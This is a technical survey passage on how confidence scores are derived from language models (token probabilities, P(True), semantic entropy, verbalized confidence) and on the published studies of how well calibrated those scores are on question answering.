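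The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each document contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in the training data is true. The documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. False factoids greatly outnumber true ones, and no unseen factoid is much more likely to be true than the others. The model also generates text without a prompt. Several of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in reality, which strengthens the result because falsehoods appear even under these conditions. But the bound becomes weaker if the assumption about unseen factoids fails. For example, if people have regular eating habits, a model can learn them and make better guesses about unseen lunches.

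Many of the questions people ask a model also fall outside the theorem, including arithmetic and anything else that follows rules. The theorem also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala count the titles of most published articles among these facts, because authors, libraries and indexes all list them. When a model invents a reference, the cause is therefore probably something else, such as a network too small to store every title.

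The theorem is about how often a model generates falsehoods, and a model can generate them often while giving each one a low probability. In the example, the 20% is spread over an enormous number of unseen factoids, so each has a tiny probability. If asked what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, an ideal model of this kind would divide its probability among many dishes, and the low probability of each would correctly indicate that it is probably wrong. The falsehood appears when the program samples one dish and prints it as a plain statement, without its probability.

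## Ways of getting a confidence score from a model

A program that prints a language model's false statement could also print the probability the model assigned to it. There are several ways to turn next-token probabilities into a confidence score, and they can give very different scores for the same answer. Other methods use only the text the model writes, so they also work when developers don't reveal token probabilities.

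Suppose a program samples ten answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", picking each token at random according to its probability. The model's vocabulary splits "Canberra" into two tokens, "Can" and "berra". The numbers in the table are invented.

| Sampled answer | Times | Token probabilities | Product (answer probability) | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
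| Canberra | 4 | 0.40, 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.629 | 0.695 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| It's Canberra | 1 | 0.20, 0.95, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.113 | 0.580 | 0.685 |
| It's Sydney | 1 | 0.20, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.057 | 0.385 | 0.483 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Half of the samples give the right answer, Canberra, in one wording or the other.

### Scores from the answer's tokens

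The simplest method needs a list of lettered options. The program writes the question and the options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads the next-token probability of each letter. It then divides each letter's probability by the total for all the letters:

$$c(k) = \frac{P(k \mid x)}{\sum_{j} P(j \mid x)}$$

Suppose the options are Sydney (A), Canberra (B), Melbourne (C) and Perth (D), and their letters get probabilities of 0.33, 0.55, 0.06 and 0.02. The remaining 0.04 goes to other tokens, so the score for B is 0.55/0.96, or 0.573. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the options must appear in the prompt. Otherwise each option's probability would be split among its possible wordings.

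The letter scores only compare the options with each other. If the list omitted Canberra, the remaining scores would still add up to 1. Most questions also come without options, and the first token of a free-form answer is a poor substitute for a letter. In the example, "Can" could begin "Canada", and "It" could begin an answer naming either city.

For free-form answers, a program can draw up its own list of candidates $\mathcal{C}$ and normalize their answer probabilities:

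$$c(a) = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{C}} P(a' \mid x)}$$

Canberra's score is 0.396/0.796, or 0.497, when the candidates are "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The score depends heavily on the list, and removing "Sydney" would raise it to 0.798. The method also leaves out the 0.170 of probability on the two answers that begin with "It's", an example of the surface-form competition that Holtzman and colleagues described.

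A length-normalized score needs no list. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$c_{\text{geo}}(a) = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/T} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Here $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $a_t$. The score is the inverse of perplexity, and adding predictable words to an answer raises it. "It's Sydney" gets 0.385 and "Sydney" gets 0.300, although the two answers mean the same thing and the model is five times as likely to write the shorter one.

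The last of these scores is a plain average. Researchers often take it over all $n$ tokens of a response $y$, including any reasoning before the final answer:

$$c_{\text{avg}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

A single unlikely token lowers the plain average of the token probabilities less than it lowers the geometric mean. For a response with nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the average is 0.892 and the geometric mean is 0.625. With either measure, a long stretch of routine wording can hide a low probability on the one word that matters.

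### Asking whether the answer is true

To compute P(True), a program shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and compares the probabilities of the two replies:

$$c_{\text{true}}(a) = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid x, a)}{P(\text{True} \mid x, a) + P(\text{False} \mid x, a)}$$

If the proposed answer is "Canberra" and the model gives "True" a probability of 0.42 and "False" a probability of 0.18, the score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.70. The wording of the answer matters less here because the model is judging a given answer instead of choosing how to phrase one.

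Kadavath and colleagues tested the method on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. Without worked examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding twenty worked examples improved the calibration but improved the ranking much less. With their largest model, at 52 billion parameters, answers that scored above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general. This advantage grew with model size.

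A model has particular trouble judging its own answers, because it only produces answers that it already rates as fairly plausible. Models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately when a smaller model had written them. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgment, though less for programs and mathematical solutions than for short answers.

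P(True) requires another run of the network over a text that includes the whole answer, which takes a lot of computation when the answer contains pages of reasoning. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) added the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, so that the program could reuse the computations already in memory. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% on average. The ECE was equal or lower in 10 of 15 tests, but for two Llama models on hard arithmetic it rose sharply, from 0.333 to 0.465 for one and from 0.251 to 0.481 for the other.

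### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Meaning-level confidence is the measure that Nakkiran and colleagues used, the share of sampled answers in the largest group. If $n_g$ of the $M$ answers fall in group $g$, it is

$$c_{\text{meaning}} = \max_g \frac{n_g}{M}$$

In the example, the groups are Canberra with five answers, Sydney with four and Melbourne with one, so the score is 0.5.

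Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a related measure called semantic entropy. A program first samples several answers. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second model checks. "Canberra" implies "Canberra or Sydney", for example, but the reverse is false, so the two stay apart. Finally, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

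$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_g P(g \mid x) \log P(g \mid x), \qquad P(g \mid x) = \sum_{a \in g} P(a \mid x)$$

The probabilities in the example add up to 0.509 for Canberra, 0.357 for Sydney and 0.100 for Melbourne. Rescaled to add up to 1, they have an entropy of 0.940. Using each city's share of the ten samples instead gives almost the same entropy, 0.943, and doesn't require access to the token probabilities. Treating each wording as a separate answer would raise the entropy of the samples to 1.42, even though the model would be no less certain about the city.

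Semantic entropy can exceed 1, and a higher value means more doubt, so it is not a confidence score in the sense used here. It can rank questions, but it has to be converted to give the probability that an answer is correct. It also describes the question as a whole, so in the example it is the same whether the program prints "Canberra" or "Sydney".

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so asking again may produce a different one. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, which reviews their work, reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence in both short answers and longer texts.

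Like meaning-level confidence, semantic entropy misses a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the results, and added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) formally describes the same limit. Semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of one model's predictions, but not epistemic uncertainty, the doubt about whether that model is the right one to trust.

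Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and checking every pair in both directions would take 90 comparisons. A program can make fewer comparisons by checking each new answer against just one member of each existing group.

### Asking for a number or a phrase

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) tested several prompts for verbalized confidence. In some, the model gave its confidence together with the answer, and in others it did so in a second exchange. Some prompts asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the program kept the most likely guess. In another version, the model chose a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely", which the researchers converted to a number using a survey of 123 people.

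Asking models for more guesses often improved their calibration. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the expected calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. Reasoning step by step before answering did not improve the calibration of the stated confidence.

The hedging in a model's prose can also serve as a confidence score. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, had a second model read each reply and rate the doubt conveyed by words such as "probably" and "might". Across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, these ratings had lower average ECE and higher average AUROC than stated numbers or token scores. For small models, part of the AUROC advantage had little to do with hedging, because the second model gave high uncertainty to replies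 that ignored the instructions, and many of those replies were also wrong.

The main weakness of stated numbers is that they depend too little on which answer is being rated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, inserted answers into the models' replies and had the models write only the probability. A correct answer got just 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of the pairs the two answers got the same number, and in 22% the wrong answer got a higher one. The wording of a correct answer mattered about twice as much. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, one accepted form of an answer got 0.114 more than another.

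Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found the same weakness in a different way. They measured how much further apart a method's scores were for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning. On SciQ the difference was 0.03 for verbalized confidence, 0.17 for a score based on the answer's token probabilities and 0.18 for P(True). In a simulation, a score equal to each question's average chance of a right answer did well on the usual measures, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it gave every answer to the same question the same value. P(IK) is computed from the question alone, so it also gives every answer to a question the same value.

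If the model writes 0.9 as its confidence in "Canberra", the methods give the following scores for that one answer.

| Method | Score for "Canberra" | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 0.573 | One pass over a question with options |
| Normalized over three candidates | 0.497 | One pass for each candidate |
| Geometric mean | 0.629 | The token probabilities from writing the answer |
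| Plain average | 0.695 | The token probabilities from writing the answer |
| P(True) | 0.700 | Another pass over the question and answer |
| Meaning-level confidence | 0.500 | Ten answers and a way to group them |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.900 | A few more generated tokens |

### Why answer tokens look certain after a chain of reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, its confidence score depends on which tokens are included. Suppose a model solving a word problem writes "17 × 6 = 92" and then gives 92 as its final answer. The correct product is 102, but a score based only on the final answer may be 0.999 because the model is repeating a number already in the text.

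The probability of the answer's tokens is $P(a \mid x, r)$, which takes the reasoning $r$ as given. The model's probability for the answer given only the question is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

If 60% of the possible chains of reasoning lead to 102 and 40% lead to 92, then $P(a \mid x)$ is about 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. But once the model has written a particular chain of reasoning $r$, $P(a \mid x, r)$ is close to 1 for whichever answer it gives. Sampling several complete responses and counting how often each final answer appears estimates $P(a \mid x)$.

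Ma and colleagues measured the effect with five open models on three sets of math word problems (GSM8K, GSMHard and SVAMP). All five models were post-trained, and each wrote out its reasoning before giving a final number. The table shows three of the models. Both scores are plain averages of token probabilities, one over the final answer and the other over the full response.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, full response |
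|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.169 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.218 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.725 | 0.636 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.175 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.144 |
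| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.017 |

For the Qwen model, the ECE of the answer tokens equals the error rate on all three sets. On GSM8K, for example, the model was wrong on 4.2% of questions and had an ECE of 0.042. A score of 1 for every answer would produce this result.

The paper states that full-response scores had lower ECE than answer-token scores for every combination of model and dataset. This is true in all 15 combinations for the plain average, but the geometric mean over the full response has two exceptions, both on SVAMP. For Llama-3.1-8B, its ECE was 0.170, effectively tied with 0.169 for the plain average over the answer tokens. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, it was 0.033 against 0.028. Some of the other differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

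Ma and colleagues explain the advantage by tracking the average token probability through the responses of Llama-3.1-8B. Right and wrong responses start alike, often with the same phrases. As the reasoning continues, the average tends to rise in responses that end in a right answer and fall in those that end in a wrong one. This gap comes from small differences added up over many tokens, and no single token is enough to identify an error.

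This explains why the full response contains more information than the final number, but the average is still not a good estimate of the chance of being right. Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.124 on GSM8K, compared with 0.258 and 0.636 on GSMHard. ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence across questions, so average confidence on GSM8K was at most 0.899. On GSMHard, if the model was overconfident throughout, it was 0.894. Confidence therefore barely fell, if at all, while accuracy dropped by two thirds. ECE was lower on GSM8K largely because accuracy there happened to be closer to 0.9.

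The full-response average contains some information about individual answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it has a Brier score of 0.131, while a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would get 0.145. The answer-token average gets 0.167, which is worse than the constant.

Ma and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and reruns it over the same response. If the predictions for the answer's tokens change from run to run, confidence should be lower. The measure of disagreement for each token is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

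$$D = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} P_r\Bigr) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} H(P_r)$$

$P_r$ is the prediction in run $r$ of $R$ runs. The confidence score is $1-D$, with negative values set to 0, averaged over the answer's tokens. About five runs were enough for a stable result. On GSMHard, this score had the lowest ECE for all five models, including 0.152 for Llama-3.1-8B.

However, the comparison favors dropout, because the researchers used 100 marked answers from each dataset to choose the dropout rate, which is how much of the network to switch off. For Llama-3.1-8B, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered the ECE on the 100 GSMHard answers from 0.308 to 0.141, but raised it from 0.159 to 0.576 on GSM8K. The dropout rate therefore acts partly as a correction fitted to each dataset, which the other scores didn't get.

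### The same answer after different prompts

Token scores also depend on the text before the answer. To isolate this effect, Kim and Kang kept each answer, its verbalized confidence and the judgment of whether it was right fixed. They changed only the prompt in which they read the answer's token probabilities, and used the geometric mean of those probabilities as the score. Their main experiment covered five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions: TriviaQA, SciQ, four MMLU subjects and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models answered in free text, without seeing options. The table gives averages over the 20 model-dataset pairs.

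| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| A request for a short guess and a probability, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, probably because a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word reply has a low probability whether it is right or wrong. Once the instruction fixes the format, the remaining uncertainty is more about the answer. Asking for a probability raised the scores but hardly changed how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones.

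With the bare question, the model's average score was below its accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, but with the full request it was above accuracy in all 20. Average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because it measures the size of the error and not its direction.

The choice of prompt could also change whether token or verbalized confidence looked better. When Kim and Kang switched from the bare question to the full request, the method with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, and the method with the higher AUROC also changed in 8. These counts include only reversals too large to attribute to chance.

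The models had written their answers in response to the full request, always choosing the most likely next token, so the answers were bound to have fairly high probabilities in that prompt. To address this objection, Kim and Kang repeated the test with answers written after the short-guess instruction. The AUROC of the token score was then 0.775 after the short-guess instruction, 0.730 in the full request and 0.573 after the bare question. Reading the score in the prompt that produced the answer helps, but the bare question does worse than the full request even when neither produced the answer.

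The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller and less consistent in base models. It was also small for four of the five main models when questions had lettered options, partly because even the simplest prompt in that test asked for a single letter. The experiments did not include models that reason before answering.

A confidence threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore not work with another. For example, an assistant that abstains below 0.5 would abstain on most questions after the bare question, where the average token score is 0.149, but would give most of the same answers after the full request, where the average is 0.732.

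### Why studies disagree about stated confidence

Tian and colleagues concluded that post-trained models can often state confidences that are better calibrated than their own probabilities. The table shows the ECE of both scores for their five models. The first number in each cell is for the model's probabilities, and the second is for its verbalized confidence with a single guess.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
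|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.256, 0.234 | 0.451, 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.219, 0.201 | 0.445, 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049 | 0.216, 0.265 | 0.432, 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204 | 0.409, 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151, 0.071 | 0.266, 0.196 | 0.405, 0.386 |

Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 cases. The abstract mentions reductions of about 50%, but with a single guess, ECE fell by half in only three cases, all on TriviaQA. Asking for four guesses produced larger reductions on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Lower ECE did not always mean better ranking of answers. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, verbalized confidence was worse than the model's probabilities at identifying which TriviaQA and SciQ answers to trust.

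The "probabilities" in this comparison are meaning-level confidence scores, which Tian and colleagues computed from ten sampled answers because token probabilities were unavailable for many of the models. For the two Claude models, they also sampled only from the most likely tokens, which would tend to make the samples agree more and so raise the scores of already overconfident models.

Later studies that favor token scores therefore don't directly contradict Tian and colleagues. Xia and colleagues compared 10 methods on 11 post-trained models. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.66, while a score from the answer's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.39 and an AUROC of 0.84. The gaps were smaller on SciQ, with an ECE of 0.15 against 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.68. Their prompts told the models to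 give only the answer, the kind of instruction that made token scores rank well for Kim and Kang. With a bare question, the comparison might have favored verbalized confidence.

Kim and Kang cite a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues that also found token confidence better than stated confidence on less common questions. Stated confidence seems to stay high when a model knows little about a subject, so comparing the two on familiar trivia makes stated confidence look more reliable than it is.

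A 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, which Kim and Kang also cite, contradicts Tian and colleagues more directly. It found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than verbalized confidence. Kim and Kang's experiment can't settle this, because it didn't vary how the answers were sampled. Xiong's and Tian's results may differ because of their models, their prompts or the way they measured agreement.

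Newer evidence favors token scores for deciding which short factual answers to trust, when the scores are available and come from the prompt that produced the answer. In Kim and Kang's main test, these scores had an average AUROC of 0.757, against 0.702 for verbalized confidence. But they were overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so a score of 0.9 would still overstate the chance that the answer is right.

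## How well calibrated models are on question answering

Published results on question answering conflict. In 2020 Jiang and colleagues asked whether language models' probabilities matched their accuracy, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Two years later Kadavath and colleagues found large base models well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, including one also used in the earlier study.

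### The negative result of 2020

Jiang and colleagues worked mainly with T5, a Google model that learned to fill in missing stretches of web text. They also tested UnifiedQA, which is T5 trained further on existing sets of questions and correct answers. For comparison, they added two smaller models, BART and GPT-2 large. Of the four, only GPT-2 is an ordinary next-token predictor.

The prompt listed the options with letters, but the program scored each option's full text instead of its letter. It computed the text's answer probability and divided it by the total for all the options. The table shows the results on two groups of multiple-choice questions. The results for the easier group are averages over several question sets on school science, reading comprehension and everyday social situations. The harder group is MMLU, which was new at the time.

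| Model | Parameters | Easier sets: accuracy | Easier sets: ECE | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3 billion | 0.313 | 0.231 | 0.268 | 0.248 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 0.359 | 0.206 | 0.274 | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.437 | 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 0.816 | 0.067 | 0.479 | 0.175 |

GPT-2 large had an accuracy of 0.272 and an ECE of 0.244 on the easier sets. Training it the same way as UnifiedQA raised its accuracy to 0.414 but left its ECE almost unchanged at 0.243. On questions whose answers had to come from a given passage, the smaller UnifiedQA had an accuracy of 0.401 and an ECE of 0.114.

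Most of the confidences were close to 0 or 1. For example, when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, UnifiedQA gave "respiration" a confidence of 1.00 and "photosynthesis", the right answer, 0.00.

These ECE values understate the miscalibration because Jiang and colleagues computed them over all the options, which can halve the gap between confidence and accuracy when there are four. For the smaller UnifiedQA on MMLU, the gap for the chosen answers alone could be as large as 0.444. In that case, the model's average confidence in its chosen answers would have been about 0.88, while only 44% were right.

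UnifiedQA's lower ECE on the easier sets is due in large part to its accuracy on them. A model that always put a probability of 1 on one of four options and was right 76.9% of the time would have an ECE of 0.116 over all the options, not much worse than UnifiedQA's 0.095. The comparison is rough because some of the easier questions have fewer options. On MMLU, an always-certain model would have an ECE of 0.282 at the smaller UnifiedQA's accuracy and 0.261 at the larger one's. The two models' measured ECEs were 0.222 and 0.175, so the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one by more than its accuracy alone would explain.

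The plain T5 results are harder to interpret because the model had not been trained to answer questions, was given no solved examples, and had an accuracy on MMLU barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Its probabilities may have reflected how likely each phrase was as text more than how well it answered the question. UnifiedQA could clearly do the task, so its results are stronger evidence of overconfidence.

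### Large base models and lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a question and its lettered options and ended with "Answer:". They used the probability the model assigned to a letter as its confidence in that option. The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, as well as MMLU, TruthfulQA, the logic problems of LogiQA and the long reading passages of QuALITY.

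The largest models' points lay close to the diagonal on the reliability diagrams, even for LogiQA, which was difficult for the models, and TruthfulQA, whose questions often elicit popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It was typically good without any solved examples and better with five. The examples were other questions from the same test, so the best results come from models that had already seen sample questions from that test.

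Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration, so high accuracy was not the reason for the good calibration.

The good results depended on the format. The same models were less well calibrated in BIG Bench's default format, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out its choice in full.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last answer option in MMLU's multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help.

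In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters only compare the listed answers with each other, so a well-calibrated probability for the best one doesn't show that the model can tell when all of them are wrong. People who ask questions without giving options need the model to recognize when all its candidate answers are wrong at least as much as they need it to compare those answers well.

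Another test suggests that the models had some ability to judge an answer on its own. Kadavath and colleagues took the correct answer and one random wrong answer to each question, showed them separately, and asked whether each was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on this task, except that it was overconfident at the extremes. Since it could judge answers one at a time, the phrase "none of the above" may itself have caused part of the trouble with that option. The true-or-false test was also easier in one respect, because a randomly chosen wrong answer is often not the most tempting one.

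### What accounts for the opposite verdicts

The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Kadavath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options in the prompt | Yes, with letters | Yes, with letters |
| Text that the score covers | The option's full wording | The letter |
| Main models | T5 and UnifiedQA, 3 and 11 billion parameters | Next-token base models, 0.8 to 52 billion parameters |
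| Solved examples | None | None or five |
| ECE | All options, equal-width bins | Top option only, equal-count bins |

Both studies showed the options, so that can't explain the disagreement, and both used MMLU, so the choice of questions can't explain all of it. The way the two groups computed ECE made the gap look smaller than it was. Scoring only the top option, as Kadavath and colleagues did, would have roughly doubled UnifiedQA's error on MMLU. Equal-width bins can have the opposite effect, but they raised ECE by only 0.03 to 0.04 in Dai and Wang's test of written confidences.

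Scoring letters instead of full answers probably explains part of the difference in calibration. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which can exaggerate a mild preference. If one of two options is three times as likely as the other at each of three tokens, it is 27 times as likely overall and gets a normalized confidence of 0.96. A single letter with the same threefold advantage would get 0.75. The effect is smaller when the prompt lists the options, because the rest of a phrase is then easy to predict from its first word. The best evidence is Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of the two formats on the same models, though it doesn't show how much UnifiedQA would have gained from letters.

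Size also matters, since larger models did better in both studies. But the larger UnifiedQA model had more parameters than two of Kadavath's four models, so size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The remaining possible explanation is training, which no study varied on its own. T5 was not trained to predict the next token, and UnifiedQA's further training raised the probability of each correct answer's exact wording without comparing it with the other options. When Jiang and colleagues trained UnifiedQA with a loss that did compare them, its ECE on MMLU fell from 0.222 to 0.144 with almost no change in accuracy. Fitting a temperature afterwards lowered the ECE further. The model's limited knowledge therefore did not make the early overconfidence unavoidable.

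The 2020 finding still holds for the models and the score used in that study. It is poor evidence about the probabilities that a large base model assigns to answer letters, though later papers sometimes cite it for that purpose.

### Letter probabilities in newer models

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) repeated the letter test on up to 20 open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Their paper, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (now titled *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*), compared base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The questions came from MMLU, the science test ARC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a quick search.

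Calibration was worse on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning. ECE was higher on the math problems and GPQA than on MMLU, where most questions test knowledge. The base and instruction-tuned models had to give a letter immediately, so their overconfidence on math was measured without the written work that people would use to solve such problems.

In most model families, instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, with a few exceptions among Mistral models. Müller and colleagues call this pattern polarization. Instruction-tuned models also tended to have a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the matching base models, but the size of the increase varied widely. It varied partly because a polarized model's ECE is close to its error rate, so an accurate model gets a low ECE even when it is polarized.

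Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral gave nearly all the probability to one answer letter after they finished reasoning. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models more often kept some probability on other letters, and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods caused the difference, because the results varied with the company rather than the model's size or design. The companies haven't published enough about their training for anyone to test this.

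The choice of prompt put the base models at a disadvantage. Müller and colleagues tried four prompts and kept the one that gave the four answer letters the highest average probability. With that prompt, the letters received 99% of the probability in instruction-tuned models but only 24% in base models. A plainer prompt without instructions raised the base models to 59% and lowered the instruction-tuned ones to 36%. To correct for this, the researchers counted only the four letters and rescaled their probabilities, which greatly improved calibration in a base model from Mistral. They had to leave out Google's Gemma 3 base model because none of the letters were among its 20 most likely tokens. The base models were still less polarized than the instruction-tuned ones.

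In most other comparisons, post-training also makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways and found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models, whether or not the prompt used the chat format. *BaseCal* (2026) cites several studies that link post-training to systematic overconfidence.

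An exception comes from Tao and colleagues, who found that Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC after post-training than before. Their measurements may explain the difference. Their token score is the geometric mean of token probabilities over the whole reply, which included brief reasoning and a stated confidence, and they excluded replies that did not follow the required format. A base model that follows such instructions badly could score poorly for reasons largely unrelated to what it knows.

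### Long answers to scientific questions

The second experiment by Müller and colleagues tested confidence in long answers. It covered 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models but left out base models because they followed the instructions too poorly. The researchers took 250 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets and three sets of calculation problems, and sampled ten responses to every prompt, for a total of 685,000 responses. Responses to GPQA questions averaged about 2,400 tokens, and those from reasoning models averaged about 4,200.

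For the multiple-choice sets, a model received one option at a time, reasoned about it and labeled it correct or incorrect. This prevents a bias toward a particular letter from affecting the result. For the calculation problems, the model reasoned and then gave a number. Müller and colleagues compared four confidence scores on the same responses.

- **Verbalized confidence.** The models used only a few numbers, most of them high. In the instruction-tuned models, these numbers had no meaningful relationship to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on GPQA and on SciBench, a set of college-level problems.
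- **P(True).** Several models gave a value near 1 to almost everything, and again there was no meaningful relationship to accuracy.
- **Claim-conditioned probability.** For each token, this method looks at the likely alternatives and measures how much of the probability goes to those that keep the meaning. It then multiplies the results. Over a thousand tokens at 0.99 each, the product is about 0.00004, so nearly every long answer got a score close to 0.
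- **Answer frequency.** This is the share of a model's sampled responses that agree with a given answer, and it is close to meaning-level confidence. It was the only score of the four that followed accuracy well, on both kinds of question. Models also disagreed with themselves more on the harder sets, as they should.

The P(True) result looks very different from that of Kadavath and colleagues, whose scores became reasonably calibrated with 20 worked examples. But they used base models and mostly short answers. In the newer test, the model had already written a long argument for its conclusion before being asked whether that conclusion was true. Müller and colleagues suggest that this commitment to one line of reasoning causes the extreme values.

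Answer frequency's success on the multiple-choice sets is only limited evidence that it works for open answers, because the score there is for a yes-or-no judgment about one option. Three out of four options are wrong, so a model that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time and would agree with itself perfectly. The calculation problems are a better test of open answers, because a model can give any number, and answer frequency did well there too. But numbers are much easier to mark and group than explanations.

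Tao and colleagues found that, across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, confidence scores separated right from wrong answers better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history, with an average AUROC more than 10% higher. This seems to contradict the finding that reasoning makes confidence less reliable, but their models could reason briefly before answering, while most of those in the letter test could not. They also measured ranking, which can be good even when confidence is too high overall.

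### Stated numbers and open-ended questions

Some of the newest commercial models don't provide their token probabilities, so outsiders have to use other scores, such as the confidence a model states or the agreement among its sampled answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models using the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. The paper's baseline is 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

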